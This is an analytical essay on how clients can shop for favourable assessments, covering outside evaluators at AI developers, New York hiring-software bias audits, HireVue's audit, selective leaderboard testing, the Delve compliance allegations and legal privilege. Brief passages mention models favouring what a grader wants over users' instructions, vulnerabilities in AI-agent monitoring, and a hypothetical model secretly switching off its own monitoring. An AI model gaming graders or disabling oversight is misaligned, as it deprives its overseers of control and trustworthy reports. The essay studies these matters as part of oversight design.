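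Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that, according to sources, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted until at least October 5 to keep strict control over what evaluators published. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, however, it kept a right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

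Anthropic's reply is better evidence than the anonymous accounts because the company had no reason to invent a power that embarrassed it. A developer can fairly want to correct mistakes, since a new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, but it could do that by checking facts and publishing a response. A right to approve the report also lets the developer block a correct one, and the developer has this right over the firms with the least reputation in the field to protect them.

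The terms that followed were milder than the reported demands. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions. A month later Transluce announced that it had editorial control at OpenAI, with the exceptions already described. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the developer's consent. If that description is accurate, some evaluators have obtained much better terms than others.

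### A published conclusion with redacted evidence

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

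That is a serious reason, especially in a study of whether AI development is speeding up dangerously, because publishing a company's best methods could speed it up further. But it is also convenient for the developer, since almost anything useful about its research could help a competitor, and readers cannot check whether each redaction was necessary.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Someone with only these figures could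 believe that Anthropic had hardly accelerated or had nearly tripled its pace. To get closer to METR's answer, they have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It did both at the top of the report, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure is much better than silent redaction, which would have left readers thinking they had seen the whole case, but it cannot replace the redacted evidence. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

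*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR itself did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore did not see all the evidence, and some of what it did see was not made public.

### A small field of evaluators

The six people Apollo Research is placing at OpenAI make up about a third of Apollo's staff, unless it has grown a great deal since January 2026. Specialisation further limits a developer's choice of evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early talks with others. But SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks, so if Anthropic disliked METR's findings, it could hardly ask SecureBio to do the same work.

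With fewer evaluators to try, a developer is less likely to find one that approves, but most of this benefit can be lost if the evaluators become too dependent on their clients. In the earlier example, a developer that could secretly try five evaluators had a 67% chance of getting an inadequate system approved. With only two, the chance falls to 36%. But if both are afraid of losing access and start to settle doubtful cases in the developer's favour, so that each passes 40% of inadequate systems instead of 20%, the chance rises to 64%, almost as high as with five stricter evaluators.

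The fear of losing access is reasonable because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An evaluator that loses access to two or three of them can no longer test much of what it exists to study, whereas an accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands. A ban on working at two developers at once would make this worse by leaving an evaluator dependent on a single company at a time. The companies do not seem to have imposed such a ban on whole organisations, since OpenAI signed its agreement with METR a month after METR's team had moved into Anthropic. But OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods, which usually restrict where people can work next. Accenture could replace someone who was unavailable for some months far more easily than Apollo could.

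Some evaluators also know developers' employees personally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

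METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, which would be hard to avoid entirely. People who know how to test frontier models have often studied, worked or lived near the people who build them. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who were independent but easy to fool. Social ties still matter for opinion shopping, because a developer that knows an evaluator's staff well can guess fairly well what they will conclude before it hires them.

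The point about authority is harder to answer, because even an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic would need the company's permission to stay. A developer has some reason not to withdraw that permission from METR, which is well known and lists its reviews on its website, because people would notice if the reviews stopped. A developer could drop a newer evaluator from its next report without anyone asking why.

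### Has a developer turned away a strict evaluator?

In the closest case, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British government AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On September 9, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

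Semafor gives no reason for Anthropic's decision to refuse the British institute. A developer that refuses one assessor and welcomes another could be opinion shopping, and British government testers can be tough, as their attack on GPT-5.5's protections showed. But Semafor also reports British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier AI, which suggests that some people in the UK saw the refusal as politics between governments. Anthropic may also have had concerns about timing or security. Showing that it was avoiding a strict evaluator would require evidence that it expected a worse result from the British institute and refused for that reason.

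It is similarly unclear why OpenAI narrowed Apollo's work. The company might have been hiding something, protecting secrets, saving its engineers' time or responding to a security worry. The talks that Reuters described concerned evaluators' future reports, so they do not show that either company had suppressed an existing one. None of these cases proves that a developer dropped or silenced an evaluator for being critical, but they do show that a developer could do so and still have a respectable explanation.

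### Unfavourable findings that evaluators published

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence that commissioned evaluators can criticise a client in public. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found in a review published that May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

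Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously well before it could do all of the work. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public reports of the model automating a key field, supported the conclusion.

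Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's first review, so METR wrote a second that took account of the expected changes. METR published both and recommended the first, which judged the report as originally received. A company that is allowed to correct its work before the final verdict will naturally get a better one. That is often good, since reviews are partly meant to improve the work. But readers who saw only the second review would not know how weak the original argument had been.

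METR also had enough information to challenge Anthropic on details. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed it a draft of the company's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of a report for an earlier review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

This kind of access mattered again in November. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite confidential version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97,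 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but only people who had read the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

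Evaluators have criticised companies' security as well. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, outsiders with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring published its shortcomings. Apollo's joint research with OpenAI found that during one form of training, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to want over users' instructions.

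All of these findings embarrassed the developer to some degree, but none came with a call to stop. In both of its reviews of the risks from automated research, METR accepted the developer's conclusion that the risk was low, but disputed the company's argument for it or how close it was to a threshold. A developer can tolerate that kind of criticism with little harm to itself, and may even gain credibility from it. Its tolerance would be tested much harder if, a week before launch, an evaluator declared a model too dangerous to release.

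The developers did not punish METR for what it published. Anthropic gave it more access three months after the critical review in May, and brought six METR staff into the company in October. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR within weeks of the report on its monitoring. This suggests that evaluators don't automatically lose access when they criticize a developer. But removing METR would probably attract more attention than removing any other evaluator, so less well-known evaluators cannot count on the same treatment.

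## What do commissioned audits of other AI products show?

Companies were commissioning audits of ordinary AI products, such as hiring software, before anyone embedded evaluators at frontier developers. The largest public record comes from New York City. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of certain software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

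### How a bias audit works

The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The auditor works out the share of each group that the software selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. The result is the group's impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens applicants from three ethnic groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
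|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| C | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.76 and keep using the tool. But a rejected applicant or a federal agency could cite the published figure in a discrimination case.

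Auditors do not all apply even this simple formula the same way. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected every audit under the law that could be found up to November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. In the example, an auditor who thinks group A is too small and uses group B instead would give group C a ratio of 0.84, which is above the line.

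### Why a missing audit may hide a bad one

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

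The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if the software's output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and the employer decides whether that is so. One company may need an audit for a tool that another can use without one. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Readers therefore cannot infer a bad result from the absence of a published audit.

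An employer with a bad audit has a reason to exploit this uncertainty, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the law's fines. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A fine was also unlikely, since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city when they wrote.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although people in the auditing business had said in interviews that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Auditors gain business from stricter enforcement, but they were describing conduct they had seen first-hand. One employer had taken down a report with ratios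 below 0.8 in two areas. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

Employers do not hide every bad result. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection of 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is roughly consistent with the earlier count, because the 13 distinct reports in that study had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. Some employers evidently thought a poor ratio for one group was safe to publish, or did not notice it.

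Selective disclosure is therefore the best explanation for at least some of the missing audits, but there is little sign of opinion shopping. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and nearly all came from the same auditor as the earlier report. As in company auditing, an employer might keep its auditor because that auditor is lenient, but 13 pairs of reports are far too few to test this with Lennox's method.

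### Audits with invented data

Much of the published work was also poor. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors made up the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone. In other audits, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Missing information about applicants was far more common. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those people out. Suppose another 20 people applied in the example above without stating their ethnicity. If all of them belonged to group C, that group's ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.63 if the tool rejected them all and rise to 0.97 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits. They found that 70% of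 the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumptions about who the missing people were, or 28% if those people resembled the other applicants.

Employers can also pool their data with other companies that use the same software, so the audit on a company's website may include hardly any of its own applicants. An honest client could do all of this, and much of it complied with the law. But one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An employer that wanted a lenient auditor could have seen this pattern in the published audits.

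Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and concluded that New York City's Local Law 144 had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies. According to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

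Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (January 2026) and RiskTemplate's April guide both still described tougher enforcement as something to prepare for.

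### What HireVue's audit covered

Some makers of hiring software commissioned audits voluntarily before New York's law existed. HireVue sells video interviews and games that score job candidates. In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The quotation was accurate, but HireVue also stated in the announcement that ORCAA had examined "a representative use case".

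ORCAA had written nearly the opposite in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). It said that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. The audit covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including students recruited on campus. It left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict a particular employer's sales figures, staff turnover or performance reviews.

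ORCAA said it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise harder questions about fairness. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that the audit still missed the kinds of model most likely to be biased. HireVue's custom assessments are a plausible example, because a model trained on past performance reviews can learn the prejudices of the managers who wrote them.

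The audit was also shallow. According to Brookings, ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents and did not analyse its data or test its models independently. ORCAA disclosed that it had taken HireVue's word on whether the company had made the promised improvements. Brookings also says that HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement, which made it harder for readers to compare the announcement with the audit.

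The audit had some value. ORCAA interviewed people who represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and the audit led HireVue to examine answers its software set aside for a human to score. HireVue found that the software did this more often for some ethnic groups than others, mainly because of very short answers, and changed how it handled them. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that a HireVue employee was struck by how many kinds of people the auditors had sought out. Still, The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) says critics widely accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt.

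The main problems were the audit's narrow scope and how HireVue described it. ORCAA stated the limits in its report, and there is no evidence that HireVue approached stricter auditors first. In 2023, HireVue hired a different auditor, DCI Consulting, for audits under New York's law (HireVue, 2023). ORCAA's verdict had been favourable and the new law required a different calculation, so the change alone gives no reason to suspect opinion shopping.

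A rival firm, Pymetrics, commissioned a much more thorough audit from researchers at Northeastern University. They had access to the data and source code and examined seven models, some chosen at random. Pymetrics did not know in advance what they would examine. It also paid its auditors, but through a grant delivered before the results, and they kept the right to publish. Brookings suspects that the auditors' finances mattered, because the academics had other sources of income while ORCAA lived by selling audits. That is reasonable, but comparing two audits cannot separate the effect of money from that of access or scope.

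### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

The best measurements of selective disclosure come from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted Meta's versions from samples of these contests collected between January and March 2025. They also found ten private versions from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had 43 versions including those on the separate leaderboard for images. The paper's conference version says that the model Meta published after the 27 tests ranked second.

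The two sides disagree about how much a company gains this way. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but they report in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points to the expected best score, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. These figures cannot both be right, because testing more versions should never reduce the gain. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result.

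The researchers' experiment on the real leaderboard is more informative. Without telling LMArena, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replies that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is only statistical noise. This is true, but a company that can publish only its best score benefits from noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. That is more than the gap in which four other models ranked.

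LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies errors about half as large. It says the gain disappears as users cast new votes on the published model. This is a good answer to the concern about luck, but a safety test that an evaluator runs once before a release has no new votes to correct a lucky result.

When the versions really differ, the advantage lasts. LMArena sees no harm in that, because it thinks a good test should help a company find its best model. But if only some companies make many attempts, a company whose models are weaker on average can outrank a better rival that submits only one. LMArena says that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, that this policy has been public since March 2024, and that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was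 disappointed that an earlier version of this reply did not address companies' freedom to pick the best of dozens of versions and leave the other scores unpublished.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. LMArena did promise that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until users had cast 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the effect of luck, but readers would still not see the discarded scores.

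### Security certificates and the Delve allegations

ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on data security without checking it. HireVue pointed to its certificates, including a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Large customers often demand a SOC 2 report before buying software, so young AI companies need one quickly. In 2026 a dispute broke out over how one supplier, Delve, had been helping clients get these reports.

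Delve sells software that is supposed to automate the work of preparing for such an audit. In March an anonymous client accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and sending clients to audit firms that approved them without a real examination (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The client says the software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. Staff allegedly said no Delve client had ever failed an audit. If unsound companies passed as well as sound ones, their customers could not use the audit to tell them apart.

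Delve denies the accusations, which its chief executive called "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* recounts that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. Delve attributes the similarity to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain the shared wording and even the error. The more serious charge, which needs proof, is that conclusions were written before an auditor had seen any evidence, and templates would not explain that.

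Inc. reports that the AI companies Wispr Flow, 11x and Lovable announced they were leaving Delve for other suppliers, though Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed, according to WeMoral. These reactions show that the accusations hurt Delve but do not establish that they were true.

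If the accusations are accurate, this was fabrication, which is worse than poor work and different from choosing among honest assessors. The arrangement resembles the tax-shelter trade because the supplier found the compliant assessor and the client bought the package. DeepDelver alleges that when clients questioned one audit firm, Delve switched to another that was just as bad. If so, the supplier was opinion shopping on behalf of hundreds of clients.

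The clients' own motives were mixed. DeepDelver's company chose Delve for its speed and for its price, which fell from $15,000 to $6,000 after the company threatened to go to a competitor. The company then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

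## Can an AI developer shop for a favourable legal opinion?

An AI developer can ask several law firms the same question and follow the most convenient answer. Outsiders would probably never find out, because the advice it rejected stays confidential.

Suppose a model running inside a company secretly switches off part of its own monitoring, and the developer has to decide whether to tell the government. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A model's deception of its developer would count only if it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and lawyers might disagree about whether the increase was material. A developer might also want a lawyer's opinion that a release complies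 with a safety law, that the company followed its own frontier AI framework, or that a change to a model is too small to require a new public report.

Little is publicly known about such opinions. Frontier developers very probably seek advice on questions like these, but this is an inference, and there is even less evidence about whether they shop for it. The nearest public evidence concerns other companies. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes the law firm's service of testing AI systems for outputs that could break the law, with clients that include companies in healthcare, life sciences and retail. The firm reports that some business teams delay involving lawyers until a product is nearly finished, hoping it will be too late to stop. This delay puts pressure on the lawyers, but it is not opinion shopping.

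### Why the search can stay hidden

In American law, attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications out of court if their purpose was to obtain or give legal advice, whether or not the advice was favourable. A listed company that changes its auditor must disclose any disagreements with the old one, but the FRONTIER Act bill has no such rule for a developer that changes lawyers. A developer could also ask a firm for its view by telephone, learn that it would be strict, and never request a written opinion.

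An assessment run through a law firm may be confidential too. Privilege can cover the work of technical consultants who help a lawyer advise a client. A separate rule protects documents that a company's lawyers or consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Companies have used both protections to try to keep investigations of cyberattacks out of court.

In 2019, a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate such incidents. It hired a law firm, and the three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work on the same payment terms but report to the lawyers. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One tried to withhold it, arguing that the report was protected because it had been prepared for the expected lawsuits.

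In *In re Capital One* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report. The judge accepted that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant began its work, but found that the bank had not shown the report would have been much different without them. Capital One had also sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for business reasons. But the judge noted that companies could protect such reports from disclosure by using a different investigator, scope or team.

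Many lawyers responded by becoming more secretive, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. Some lawyers now preferred investigators who had never worked for the client, even though such investigators knew less about its systems. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. Lawyers were especially likely to do this when the client's security had been poor. The interviews cannot establish how common the practice is among all lawyers, but they show that it is a normal option.

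An AI developer that copied this practice would have no unfavourable report to hide, so a law requiring developers to publish every finished report would not expose it.

Companies find it harder to protect tests they run before anything has gone wrong. The health insurer Premera tried to withhold security audits done in the two years before its 2015 breach, but a court refused to allow it because the audits were a normal part of its business. Schwarcz and colleagues think privilege would probably cover a test done before an incident if its only purpose was to help a lawyer judge whether the client was meeting its legal obligations. By the same reasoning, courts would seldom protect a routine safety evaluation of a new model, but they might protect an investigation of an incident.

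Developers can try to bring more of their testing under legal privilege. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, recommend running two separate sets of tests, one for business purposes and one under outside lawyers looking for legal risks. They thought courts would probably protect the second set, though no court had ruled directly on this when they wrote. One good reason to want this protection is that a company may look harder for faults if its opponents cannot use the results against it. But a developer could also publish the business tests and withhold worse results from the legal ones.

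Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers can question employees under oath about what a system does, even if the employees learned it from a protected report. This seriously limits a developer's ability to hide an unfavourable evaluation, but it is less of an obstacle to hiding an unfavourable legal opinion, since the developer can disclose every fact and still conceal what its lawyers concluded from them.

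### Using one opinion can expose the others

Suppose three law firms consider the incident with the monitoring. Two advise the developer to report it and the third does not. The developer follows the third, and people harmed in a later accident sue. If the developer tells the court that it relied on its lawyers, its opponents can ask for the rest of the advice on the same question, because courts do not let a company rely on favourable advice while using privilege to withhold unfavourable advice. According to Eichen and colleagues, courts are more likely to order wider disclosure if the company has revealed only what helps it.

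The two rejected opinions could then hurt the developer more than the favourable one helps, because they would show that the developer had been warned. This makes opinion shopping risky for a developer that expects to use the opinion in court. But the developer can usually keep all three opinions private by not raising the defence, and the favourable one may already have satisfied a worried board. A careful developer might also ask each firm a slightly different question, and later argue that the rejected opinions were about something else.

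### Would the opinion protect the developer?

Buyers of tax shelters wanted opinion letters mainly because a letter could protect them from a penalty. So far, AI developers have less to gain from such a letter.

The closest parallel is an exception in the FRONTIER Act bill. The bill would require a developer to publish a report when it released a new model, and would ban it from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or giving a false impression in the report. The ban would not apply to statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar exception, which also covers what a large developer says about following its own framework. A developer could offer a lawyer's opinion as evidence of good faith. But neither exception mentions legal advice, and the statement must be reasonable as well as honest, so an opinion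 based on doubtful facts might not help.

The bill has no such exception for failing to report an incident. A developer that followed lenient advice and reported 30 days late could face a penalty of up to $30 million, at $1 million a day. A court might set a lower penalty because the developer had taken advice, but the bill doesn't require it to.

A legal opinion could be more useful to an executive who risks prison. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who willfully violated the order could get up to ten years in prison. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. A lawyer's opinion that a new model fell outside that phrase might help an executive argue that a violation was not willful. The company could still face a civil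 penalty of up to $10 million a day.

A Connecticut law signed in May 2026 gives favourable assessments some value in court, though these are assessments of AI models and not legal opinions. The state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would check models against defined risks in a pilot programme from July 2027 to June 2030. According to *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by the legislature's Office of Legislative Research, verification would be admissible only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by the model, and only for the kinds of harm the IVO had checked. A company would lose this benefit if it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make the corrections it required. In cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, verification would be inadmissible and provide no defence.

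This is almost the reverse of the tax rule, which protected shelter buyers against the government. Companies would still have a reason to shop among IVOs, because each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it. The state must set minimum standards for each one, but five approved IVOs could differ in strictness.

For hiring software, the same law makes lenient assessments less useful. In discrimination cases, a court may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, including its quality, scope and results, and how the employer responded to them. BABL AI, which sells audits, points out that old or narrow tests can count against an employer. An employer that hired a lenient auditor would therefore give its opponents grounds to challenge its testing.

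California's SB 813 would have made a favourable assessment much more valuable. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers could have gained protection from tort liability (having to pay for harm they cause) by meeting the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. Under this and similar proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organization. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

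Suppose, as an invented example, that a product has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and that the developer would lose the resulting lawsuit half the time. The developer's expected cost is $10 million. If Connecticut-style evidence reduced the chance of losing from 50% to 40%, it would cut that cost by $2 million. A complete shield would remove all $10 million and leave the injured people to bear the loss. With the shield, the developer would have five times as much to gain from finding an organization that would approve the product.

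### How far the comparison with tax shelters holds

The tax-shelter trade depended on selling nearly the same opinion letter hundreds of times. There are too few frontier AI developers for that, and their lawyers would have to consider the facts of each release or incident.

Regulators may also have a better chance of learning the facts, because a new frontier model usually gets plenty of attention, while a tax shelter could go unnoticed among millions of returns. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give an IVO access to their staff and unredacted records, and the government could demand the IVO's full report and supporting materials. Officials who had the facts could reject a lawyer's conclusion without seeing the opinion. They would be in a weaker position if something went wrong inside a company, its lawyers decided that no report was due, and neither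 the IVO nor an employee alerted them.

The comparison would be much stronger if a legislature revived SB 813's shield, which could happen according to AI Frontiers, and let a private lawyer's opinion trigger it. A mass market could also develop among companies that use AI but do not train it. Thousands of hospitals, shops and employers may buy products built on the same few models and face similar legal questions. A software supplier could get one favourable opinion from an agreeable law firm and include it with every sale, much as KPMG packaged its shelters with Sidley's letters. DLA Piper's client list shows that such companies already pay for legal testing, but not that anyone sells them standard approvals.

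Vague legal standards would make favourable opinions easier to write. The FRONTIER Act bill would count a model's risks as acceptably reduced if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A lawyer could then approve almost any model by assuming large enough benefits, much as the BLIPS letters relied on an assumed chance of profit.

The clearest evidence that a frontier developer had shopped for a legal opinion would be records showing that it asked several law firms about the same release and followed only the most favourable advice. Because of legal privilege, those records would probably have to come from a lawsuit, a leak or, as with KPMG's emails, a subpoena.

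## Which safeguards work while the client still chooses the assessor?

A company listed in the United States that replaces its auditor must announce the change within four business days. This is one of several rules that let the client choose its auditor but try to make that choice harder to abuse. Researchers have studied the effects of most of these rules, though usually on audit quality in general and only sometimes on opinion shopping.

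### Announcing a change of auditor

American securities rules remove some of the secrecy that helps clients shop for opinions. When a public company changes auditors, it must announce the change on a Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events as they happen. A regulation called Item 304 determines what the company must disclose.

According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a company that changes auditors must state whether the old auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and whether the board or one of its committees approved the decision. It must also report any unfavourable opinion from the past two years and any disagreement that the auditor would have mentioned in the audit report if it had not been settled. This includes disagreements that were resolved to the auditor's satisfaction.

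A company that changes auditors has a reason to describe the split gently, so it must show its account to the former auditor and ask for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that if the auditor will not write one, the company must disclose that too. The letter is usually a formality. When the American software company Ebix changed auditors in 2018, its former auditor agreed with the company's account in two sentences (Cherry Bekaert, 2018).

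Ebix's next auditor change came when the accounting firm RSM resigned on February 15, 2021, before finishing the audit for 2020. RSM said it had asked repeatedly about the purpose of large, unusual transactions in Ebix's gift-card business in India and had not received enough evidence. Ebix (2021) reported the resignation and RSM's reasons on February 19, the last day allowed, along with a dispute over $30 million. Ebix had moved the money into its lawyers' trust account for an acquisition and still counted it as cash, while RSM thought it belonged under other current assets. Ebix wrote that it considered the dispute "an initial difference of opinion based on incomplete facts" and not a disagreement in the SEC's sense.

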